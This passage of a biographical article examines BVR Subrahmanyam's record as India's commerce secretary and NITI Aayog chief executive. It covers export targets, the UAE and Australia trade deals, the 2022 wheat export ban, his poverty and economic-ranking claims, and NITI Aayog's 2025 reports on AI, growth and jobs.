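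The other $87 billion is harder to explain. "Recovery after Covid" is not quite the right description, because exports other than petroleum had fallen by only 2% in the pandemic year and had little lost ground to make up. World demand and world prices had risen together. The finance ministry's survey charts global goods trade at $17.6 trillion in 2020 and $22.2 trillion in 2021, a rise of 26%. If India's exports had simply kept pace, they would have reached:

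291.8 × 22.2 ÷ 17.6 ≈ $368 billion

Starting from 2019–20 instead gives about $366 billion. So India exported some $50 billion more than it would have if its exports had only kept pace with world trade, and without that margin it would have missed the target. This estimate probably overstates India's performance, since its financial year included the first three months of 2022, when oil prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine. But India's share of world goods exports also rose, from 1.6% to 1.8%. It had been 1.7% before the pandemic.

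India's official price and volume data are too erratic to show reliably how much more the country actually shipped. In the Reserve Bank of India's *Index Numbers and Terms of Foreign Trade* (2025), export prices rose by only 2.5% in 2021–22 and volumes by 63%, which together would imply a 67% rise in value. *Selected Statistics of Foreign Trade of India 2021-22* (2023), published by DGCI&S, the government office that also compiles the indices, gives the actual rise in rupees as 46%. The indices also show volumes falling by more than a fifth the next year, when export earnings were still growing.

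Private estimates attribute much more of the growth to prices. Business Standard's *Time to harvest the tailwind in exports* compared April to August 2021 with the same months before the pandemic and found that export value rose 23% but volume only 7.7%. In *Are exports holding up?*, the HSBC economist Pranjul Bhandari (2022) removed price changes sector by sector and found that exports of high-technology goods such as phones, machinery and medicines had grown strongly, while textiles, food, chemicals and refined fuel were roughly back at pre-pandemic levels. An economist at India's Export-Import Bank partly disagreed, saying in BloombergQuint's *$400 Billion In Exports* that volumes had risen across commodities and that higher prices did not explain all of the growth. Both accounts can be right, since volumes could have risen widely while prices rose faster.

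High prices raised India's import bill by more than its export earnings, an effect that a target for exports alone does not measure. Imports grew by 55%, faster than exports, and the trade deficit nearly doubled to $192 billion, 19% above its level in 2019–20. The bill for imported petroleum rose by $78 billion, twice the gain in petroleum exports.

Chitravanshi and Nandi's *BVR Subrahmanyam new NITI CEO* credits him with "a key role" in the export plan, which seems fair. But the plan was a lesser cause of the export growth. The Ministry of Finance's *Economic Survey 2021-2022* lists the government's "aggressive export push" last among the causes, after recovering markets, foreign stimulus spending and commodity prices. In Outlook Business' *India's Export Growth Euphoria For FY22 Is Much Ado About Little*, a sceptical professor at Copenhagen Business School pointed out that India's exports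 had also jumped by 40% in 2010–11, and then grew by an average of 1.1% a year until 2018–19.

The professor has since proved mostly right. Kumar noted in *Is India's exports growth momentum sustainable?* that, as of May 2022, the ministry had not set a new target for the following year. Goods exports in 2024–25 were about $437 billion, less than 4% above the 2021–22 record and far below the path to $1 trillion by 2027–28.

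### The agreements with the UAE and Australia

Subrahmanyam told the business lobby in August 2021 that India was negotiating about 20 trade agreements and speeding up six of them. India signed two while he was secretary. The government had changed direction since 2019, when it withdrew from a large Asian trade pact.

India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) opened trade talks in September 2021 and signed an agreement on 18 February 2022. According to the government, the negotiations took 88 days. The UAE agreed to cut or remove duties on 97% of its tariff lines (customs categories for goods), and India on about 90%. The agreement also covers services, investment and digital trade, and slightly lowers the duty on a fixed quantity of gold. India had signed a deal with Mauritius, a far smaller trading partner, the year before. Financial Express' *Good going for goods exports* (2022) overlooks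 that deal when it calls the UAE pact India's first such agreement with any economy in over a decade.

The agreement took effect on 1 May 2022. Both governments aimed to reach $100 billion a year in goods trade within five years, and Subrahmanyam said, as he sent off the first shipment of jewellery, that they could do much better than that. By the commerce ministry's figures, trade reached $100 billion in 2024–25, two years early:

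| Goods trade, US$ billion | 2021–22 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Exports to the UAE | 28.0 | 36.6 |
| Imports from the UAE | 44.8 | 63.4 |
| Exports to Australia | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Imports from Australia | 16.8 | 15.5 |

Exports to the UAE grew by 31% while India's total exports barely changed, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that the agreement helped. Dubai re-exports much of what it buys, and oil and precious metals cause large swings in the totals. Imports from the UAE grew even faster than exports, and India's trade deficit with the country widened from about $17 billion to $27 billion.

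Talks with Australia had begun in 2011 and stalled. The two governments restarted them in September 2021 and signed an interim agreement on 2 April 2022, leaving the harder subjects for a fuller one. Australia removed duties on most Indian goods when the agreement took effect that December, and on the rest in January 2026. It also stopped taxing some of the offshore income of Indian technology firms. India lowered duties on coal, wool, wine and other goods, but kept its protection for dairy and most staple crops.

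Goyal expected trade with Australia to rise from about $27 billion, including services, to between $45 billion and $50 billion in five years. Goods trade has so far not grown. The surge in India's exports came before the agreement. The Hindu reported a 94% rise in the preceding months and linked it to Australia's trade dispute with China. The agreement may have helped exporters keep that gain, but the totals do not show that it added much.

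The speed of both negotiations depended on political backing in all three capitals. Officials below Subrahmanyam led the teams, and Goyal closed the deals. Subrahmanyam's part was to keep several sets of talks moving at once in a department used to slow ones. He had also named the British and Canadian talks as priorities, but neither concluded before he retired.

### The wheat export ban

Wheat was one of the department's successes in April 2022. The government press office's *Highest Ever Merchandise Exports* (PIB, 2022) reported that India had exported wheat worth Rs 15,890 crore in 2021–22, 273% more than the year before. The war in Ukraine had disrupted supplies from two of the world's main wheat exporters, and India hoped to replace some of them. On 12 May the government said it would send trade delegations to nine countries to sell more wheat, but it banned wheat exports the next day.

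Domestic pressures prompted the decision. A heatwave in March had damaged the crop, private traders were outbidding the government's grain buyers, and consumer inflation had reached 7.8%, the highest in eight years. Subrahmanyam defended the decision to reporters on 14 May, alongside the secretaries for food and agriculture. He described it as a way of directing the trade rather than ending it, so that India could secure its own supply, help countries in need and keep grain away from hoarders. The order still allowed sales to other governments and shipments for which buyers' banks had already guaranteed payment.

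This was a reasonable case for restricting exports, but it did not explain why the government had been promoting them a day earlier, when it had already cut its estimate of the harvest. The redirected trade did not last either. The Reserve Bank of India's *Index Numbers of Exports* (2025), which sets 2012–13 at 100, shows the volume of wheat exports falling from 103 in 2021–22 to 68 in 2022–23, 3 in 2023–24 and zero in 2024–25. The commerce department issued the order, but food prices are a matter for the whole cabinet, so Subrahmanyam was probably more the order's spokesman than its author.

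### Reorganisation and retirement

In August 2022 Goyal and Subrahmanyam presented a plan to rebuild the department around a new goal of $2 trillion in exports of goods and services by 2030. They wanted a dedicated body to promote Indian trade abroad, more specialists on a stronger negotiating staff, and better use of trade data. The call for specialists was sensible, since generalist officers who change posts every few years often face career negotiators. But Subrahmanyam had only weeks left to act on the plan. The government mentioned the restructuring again in the foreign trade policy of March 2023, but it does not appear to have created the separate promotion body in the form they proposed.

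Subrahmanyam retired on 30 September 2022. According to Editorji's *B V R Subrahmanyam is new Niti Aayog CEO*, the government then gave him a two-year contract as chairman and managing director of the India Trade Promotion Organisation, the state-owned company that runs trade fairs and Delhi's main exhibition ground. He held the post for less than five months before the Appointments Committee moved him to NITI Aayog in February 2023.

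## Chief executive of NITI Aayog, 2023–2026

Modi's government created NITI Aayog in January 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, which had written five-year plans and distributed grants to the states. The finance ministry took over the grants. NITI Aayog publishes policy studies, advises ministries, ranks states and districts on measures such as health and schooling, and evaluates government programmes. Ministries and states can ignore its advice, so its influence depends on persuasion and the prime minister's backing.

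The prime minister chairs NITI Aayog and its Governing Council, which includes the states' chief ministers. A vice chairman, who has the rank of a cabinet minister, leads the policy work with a few full-time members. The chief executive has the rank of a secretary and runs the organisation. Prokerala's *IAS officer Anurag Jain appointed NITI Aayog CEO* (2026) says the job also includes coordinating reforms with ministries and states. Subrahmanyam therefore ranked below the vice chairman, the economist Suman Bery, though he often spoke for the institution in public.

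The Appointments Committee chose him on 20 February 2023 to replace Parameswaran Iyer, who was leaving for the World Bank, Outlook Business reported. His two-year contract began on 24 February. The committee later extended it to 24 February 2026, according to Daily Excelsior's *NITI Aayog CEO BVR gets extension* (2025). When it was extended, his seminar remarks about Modi and the states' taxes had been public for a year, so they evidently did not lose him the post.

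### The plan for 2047

The government wants India to be a developed country by 2047, the centenary of independence, and calls this goal Viksit Bharat ("developed India"). NITI Aayog had to merge the proposals of ten groups of senior officials into one national plan. In October 2023 Subrahmanyam said that the plan would be ready by December and that Modi would release it in January 2024.

In July 2024 NITI Aayog gave the Governing Council an "approach paper" rather than the full plan. It set a target of a $30 trillion economy and an income of $18,000 per person. India's economy was then worth about $3.4 trillion by the paper's figures, so it would have to grow by roughly 9.5% a year in current dollars for 24 years. The full plan does not appear to have been published before Subrahmanyam left. NITI Aayog published sector studies, and several states, including Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat, wrote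 their own plans.

The city programme, called "growth hub", made more progress. Subrahmanyam announced it in July 2023 for about 20 cities, and NITI Aayog started with Mumbai, Surat, Varanasi and Visakhapatnam. Under the programme, planners treat a city and the districts around it as one economy and choose industries and projects for the whole region. Indian master plans mostly regulate land use and often stop at the city limits.

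The plans for Mumbai and Surat came out in 2024. The Mumbai plan set a target of raising the region's output from $140 billion to $300 billion by 2030, which would be unusually fast growth for a large, established city. The central budget of February 2026 offered each "city economic region" Rs 5,000 crore over five years, with regions competing for the money. When Subrahmanyam left that month, the programme had produced plans and a promise of funding, but it was too early to see any effect on growth. Getting the idea into the budget was a success for NITI Aayog, which cannot fund projects itself.

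### Trade and tariffs

Subrahmanyam supported free trade more openly as head of NITI Aayog than he had as commerce secretary. In November 2024 he said that India should join both big Asia-Pacific trade pacts, including the one it had withdrawn from in 2019. He argued that small manufacturers would benefit most, and that Vietnam, Mexico and others had gained more than India from companies moving production out of China. He also argued that high import duties hurt Indian industry.

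This contradicted his former minister, Goyal, who had said weeks earlier that the pact India left in 2019 would amount to a free trade agreement with China. India joined neither pact while Subrahmanyam was in office. Instead, it opened its markets through separate deals, signing one with Britain in July 2025 and concluding talks with the European Union in January 2026.

Subrahmanyam's forecast about American tariffs was too hopeful. In December 2024 he said Donald Trump's threatened tariffs on China and other countries were an opportunity for India, which he compared to a cricket fielder who could catch or drop the ball coming straight at him. Trump raised the tariff on most Indian goods to 50% in August 2025, among the highest rates on any country, and agreed in February 2026 to cut it to 18%.

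### Was poverty down to 5%?

In February 2024 the statistics ministry released its first household consumption survey in over a decade, covering August 2022 to July 2023. Subrahmanyam said it showed that poverty had fallen to about 5% or less. The last official estimate, for 2011–12, was 21.9%.

He reached this figure by a shortcut. The survey groups people by how much they spend. He adjusted the old poverty line for inflation and found it about equal to the average spending of the poorest 5%. He reasoned that anyone outside that group was above the line. He called this his own assessment and left the exact figure to economists.

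Economists at the State Bank of India soon published their own inflation-adjusted lines, which make it possible to check his reasoning:

| Rupees per person per month | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty line, 2022–23 | 1,622 | 1,929 |
| Average spending of poorest 5%, 2022–23 | 1,373 | 2,001 |
| Poverty line, 2023–24 | 1,632 | 1,944 |
| Average spending of poorest 5%, 2023–24 | 1,677 | 2,376 |

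The shortcut worked for the cities but not for the villages, where the poverty line was 18% higher than the poorest group's average. The bank estimated poverty in 2022–23 at 7.2% in rural areas and 4.6% in urban ones, or a little over 6% overall. Its estimates for 2023–24 were 4.9% and 4.1%. But it had raised its rural line by less than 1% while consumer prices rose by about 5%, so the second estimate is probably somewhat low.

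Critics also pointed out that the new survey covered more items and visited each household three times, which tends to record more spending than the method behind the old poverty line. Some of the apparent fall in poverty may therefore reflect better measurement. Opposition politicians asked why a country with so few poor people was giving free grain to about 800 million. That argument is weaker, because a 2013 law entitles roughly two-thirds of the population to subsidised grain whether or not they are below the poverty line.

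Later estimates mostly support Subrahmanyam's figure if "poverty" means extreme poverty, though it was a little too low for the year he was describing. In June 2025 the World Bank estimated that 5.3% of Indians lived on less than $3 a day in 2022–23. It estimated that 23.9% lived on less than $4.20 a day, the line it considers more suitable for countries at India's level of income.

### Was India the fourth-largest economy?

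The other claim was less sound. After a Governing Council meeting on 24 May 2025, Subrahmanyam told reporters that India had overtaken Japan as the world's fourth-largest economy. He stressed that the data came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), not from him.

The IMF's April 2025 tables put India ahead of Japan, at $4,187.0 billion against $4,186.4 billion. But these were forecasts for the whole of 2025, which for India meant the financial year ending in March 2026, then less than two months old. Japan was still ahead in 2024, the last complete year. The forecast gap was only about one part in 7,000, so a slight movement in the yen or the rupee could reverse it.

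Arvind Virmani, a member of NITI Aayog, corrected him within days. Virmani said India was in the process of becoming the fourth-largest economy and that he expected it to get there by the end of 2025, once a full year of data was available. The government nevertheless repeated Subrahmanyam's claim in its review of the year that December.

By then the IMF had changed its forecast. In October 2025 it projected Japan's economy at $4.28 trillion for 2025 and India's at $4.13 trillion. The rupee then fell past 90 to the dollar in December, which further reduced the dollar value of India's output. Subrahmanyam had presented a forecast as something that had already happened, and the forecast turned out to be wrong. The ranking is also a poor measure of living standards, since Japan's income per head was about twelve times India's.

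### Artificial intelligence and growth

Subrahmanyam made his main statements on artificial intelligence (AI) over less than two months in the autumn of 2025, when NITI Aayog published one report on AI and growth and another on AI and jobs. Its Frontier Tech Hub, led by Debjani Ghosh, a former head of the software industry association Nasscom, produced both reports with outside consultants. He signed a foreword to each.

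NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), written with McKinsey, starts from an economy of $3.6 trillion in 2024. At 5.7% growth a year it would reach $6.6 trillion by 2035, and at the government's target of 8% it would reach $8.3 trillion. AI could supply much of the $1.7 trillion difference:

| Source of growth | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Wider use of AI in industry | 30–35% |
| Research and development with AI | at least 20–30% |
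| New technology services | 15–20% |

Together these come to 65–85% of the gap, or about $1.1–1.4 trillion. Subrahmanyam keeps to the report's percentages in his foreword. However, The Tribune's *AI to create new job opportunities* quotes him as saying at the launch on 15 September that AI would add "at least 2 trillion dollars extra by 2035", which is more than the entire gap.

Even the lower figure depends on a pessimistic starting point. The report gives India's current growth rate as 5.7%, but official growth in 2024–25 was 6.5%. At that pace the economy would reach about $7.2 trillion by 2035 without extra help from AI, and the gap would shrink to $1.1 trillion.

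The best-documented part of the forecast is the $500–600 billion from wider use of AI in industry. McKinsey modelled about 850 occupations and 2,100 work activities, using 2022 employment and output as the baseline, and estimated how much of this work AI and robots could take over by 2035. It assumed that displaced workers would find other work in the same industry, at the same productivity or up to 20% below it, so the model cannot provide evidence about unemployment.

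Yet at the launch Subrahmanyam said there was "certainly going to be an increase in jobs" and "I am not worried about that". He compared AI to computers, which had created more work than they destroyed. He said NITI Aayog would soon publish another report to "tell you how AI is going to create more jobs".

### The job scenarios

The second report was less reassuring. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), written with Boston Consulting Group and Nasscom, covers only technology and customer service workers. It gives a low and a high scenario for 2031:

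| Million jobs | 2023 | 2031, low | 2031, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 7.5–8.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Customer service | 2.0–2.5 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Both | 9.5–10.5 | 7.8 | 13.1 |

In her foreword, Ghosh wrote that India could lose 1.5 million technology jobs or create up to 4 million. This comparison is lopsided because the loss is the smallest that the table allows for technology alone, while the gain is close to the largest for technology and customer service combined. On a like-for-like basis, India could lose 1.7–2.7 million jobs or gain 2.6–3.6 million.

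The scenarios depend mainly on two assumptions about companies that sell technology services: their revenue grows by 3–9% a year, and the price they charge per full-time worker rises by 5–8%, as AI makes each worker more productive. The number of workers they need then changes by roughly the difference:

low: 3% − 8% = −5% a year

high: 9% − 5% = +4% a year

Applying the exact rates to 7.75 million workers for eight years gives about 5.3 million and 10.5 million. The published range, which is adjusted for technology workers in other industries, is slightly narrower.

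This arithmetic raises a problem for NITI Aayog's main recommendation, an "India AI Talent Mission" that would put AI into school and university courses, retrain current workers, and attract researchers with grants and a special visa. The mission would also work with the government's existing AI programme on shared data and computing power. Training helps firms that cannot find skilled staff, and the report estimates that India has only half the AI specialists it needs. But employment grows in these scenarios only if sales rise faster than output per worker. That depends heavily on foreign customers, who may choose AI services in their own countries over Indian ones. The report lists this competition as a risk but still describes the outcome as a matter of India's choices.

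Subrahmanyam endorsed the mission in his foreword as "both timely and essential". After the report came out, he sounded much more worried than in September. "You do nothing... you are bound to lose jobs," he said, according to Rediff's *AI Threat* (2025). He described addressing blank-faced graduates at an engineering college, and said 60% of the class at some colleges had found no job through campus recruitment. He also said a large technology company had just cut nearly 20,000 jobs in a quarter and that this would happen again in the next one.

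Some of his numbers went beyond the report. He suggested that technology employment could reach 12 million, and that the loss of 2 million jobs might affect another 20–30 million people who depended on those workers' spending. In a speech in Bengaluru on 5 November, he said that AI would displace about four million jobs and create six million, according to People Matters' *India’s education system is failing its youth, warns NITI Aayog CEO*. Neither of these figures appears in the jobs report.

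He told the same audience that AI would remove roles rather than jobs, and that schools should teach job skills as part of ordinary education. Kannan (2025), in *AI not going to remove jobs, it will create new tasks*, also reports his claim that only 4% of India's workforce is skilled, against 80–90% around the world. The 4% figure is close to official estimates of the share with formal vocational training, but 80–90% is not a world average. In the skills ministry's 2015 comparison, only Japan and South Korea were at 80% or more, while Germany was at 75% and the United States at 52%.

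### Technology employment in 2026

So far, employment growth has been closer to the high scenario than the low one. In February 2026 Nasscom estimated that the industry employed about 5.9 million people, roughly 2% more than a year earlier. Nasscom defines the industry more narrowly than NITI Aayog does, so only the growth rates are comparable. The low scenario implies a fall of about 3% a year from 2023, and the high scenario implies a rise of about 3% a year.

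Within that total, multinationals were hiring for their own technology offices in India while some of the big outsourcing firms shrank. Subrahmanyam's example matches Tata Consultancy Services, the largest of these firms, which lost nearly 20,000 staff in the third quarter of 2025. He was right that the cuts would continue, though the next quarter's fall was smaller, at about 11,000.

One good year is weak evidence about 2031. The report estimates that AI makes software development 10–20% more productive, based on a few dozen client pilots. AI agents can now do far more programming on their own than the tools of that period could, so the gain is likely to be larger than the report's estimate. Customers may buy more software as it gets cheaper, but if they don't, even the low scenario could be too optimistic.

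The government's chief economic adviser was also more cautious about AI than Subrahmanyam had been in September. The adviser warned that AI suits rich countries with shrinking workforces better than India, which needs 8 million new jobs a year, according to Semafor's *India warns over AI’s threat to youth population* (2026).

### Regulation and safety

Subrahmanyam said little about regulating AI and, in the published accounts of these speeches, nothing about the safety of AI systems. His closest remark to the subject came at a financial technology conference on 7 October 2025, where he warned against a situation in which "regulation stymies innovation to a point that innovation happens elsewhere". Rediff's *Niti Aayog CEO* (2025) shows that he was talking about finance, where he wanted regulators to set rules for each activity rather than each type of institution, and to let firms test new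 products under supervision. He then discussed AI, but only its effects on jobs and efficiency.

His two forewords do not mention safety or regulation either. The growth report does, mainly in its banking chapter, where NITI Aayog recommends that banks disclose their use of AI to customers, report incidents and test their systems against attack, with independent audits for high-risk systems. These are ordinary consumer and financial protections. The jobs report quotes Elon Musk's warning that AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but only as an example of a gloomy view, and then returns to the subject of jobs.

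### Departure

Subrahmanyam's term ended on 24 February 2026 without another extension. NewsDrum reported the same day that the government had given his duties to Nidhi Chhibber, who already ran NITI Aayog's monitoring and evaluation office. She did both jobs for almost six months.

On 22 July the Appointments Committee named Anurag Jain, an IAS officer of the 1989 batch, chief executive for up to two years, and he took charge on 17 August. Like Subrahmanyam, Jain had been a joint secretary in the Prime Minister's Office and the chief secretary of a state, Madhya Pradesh, according to NITI Aayog. *Centre Appoints Anurag Jain as NITI Aayog CEO* (2026) notes that the economist Ashok Kumar Lahiri had by then become vice chairman.

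The government does not appear to have announced a new post for Subrahmanyam. He has continued to write about technology, including a March 2026 India Today article with Ghosh on what India could learn from China's investment in the field (NITI Aayog, 2026).
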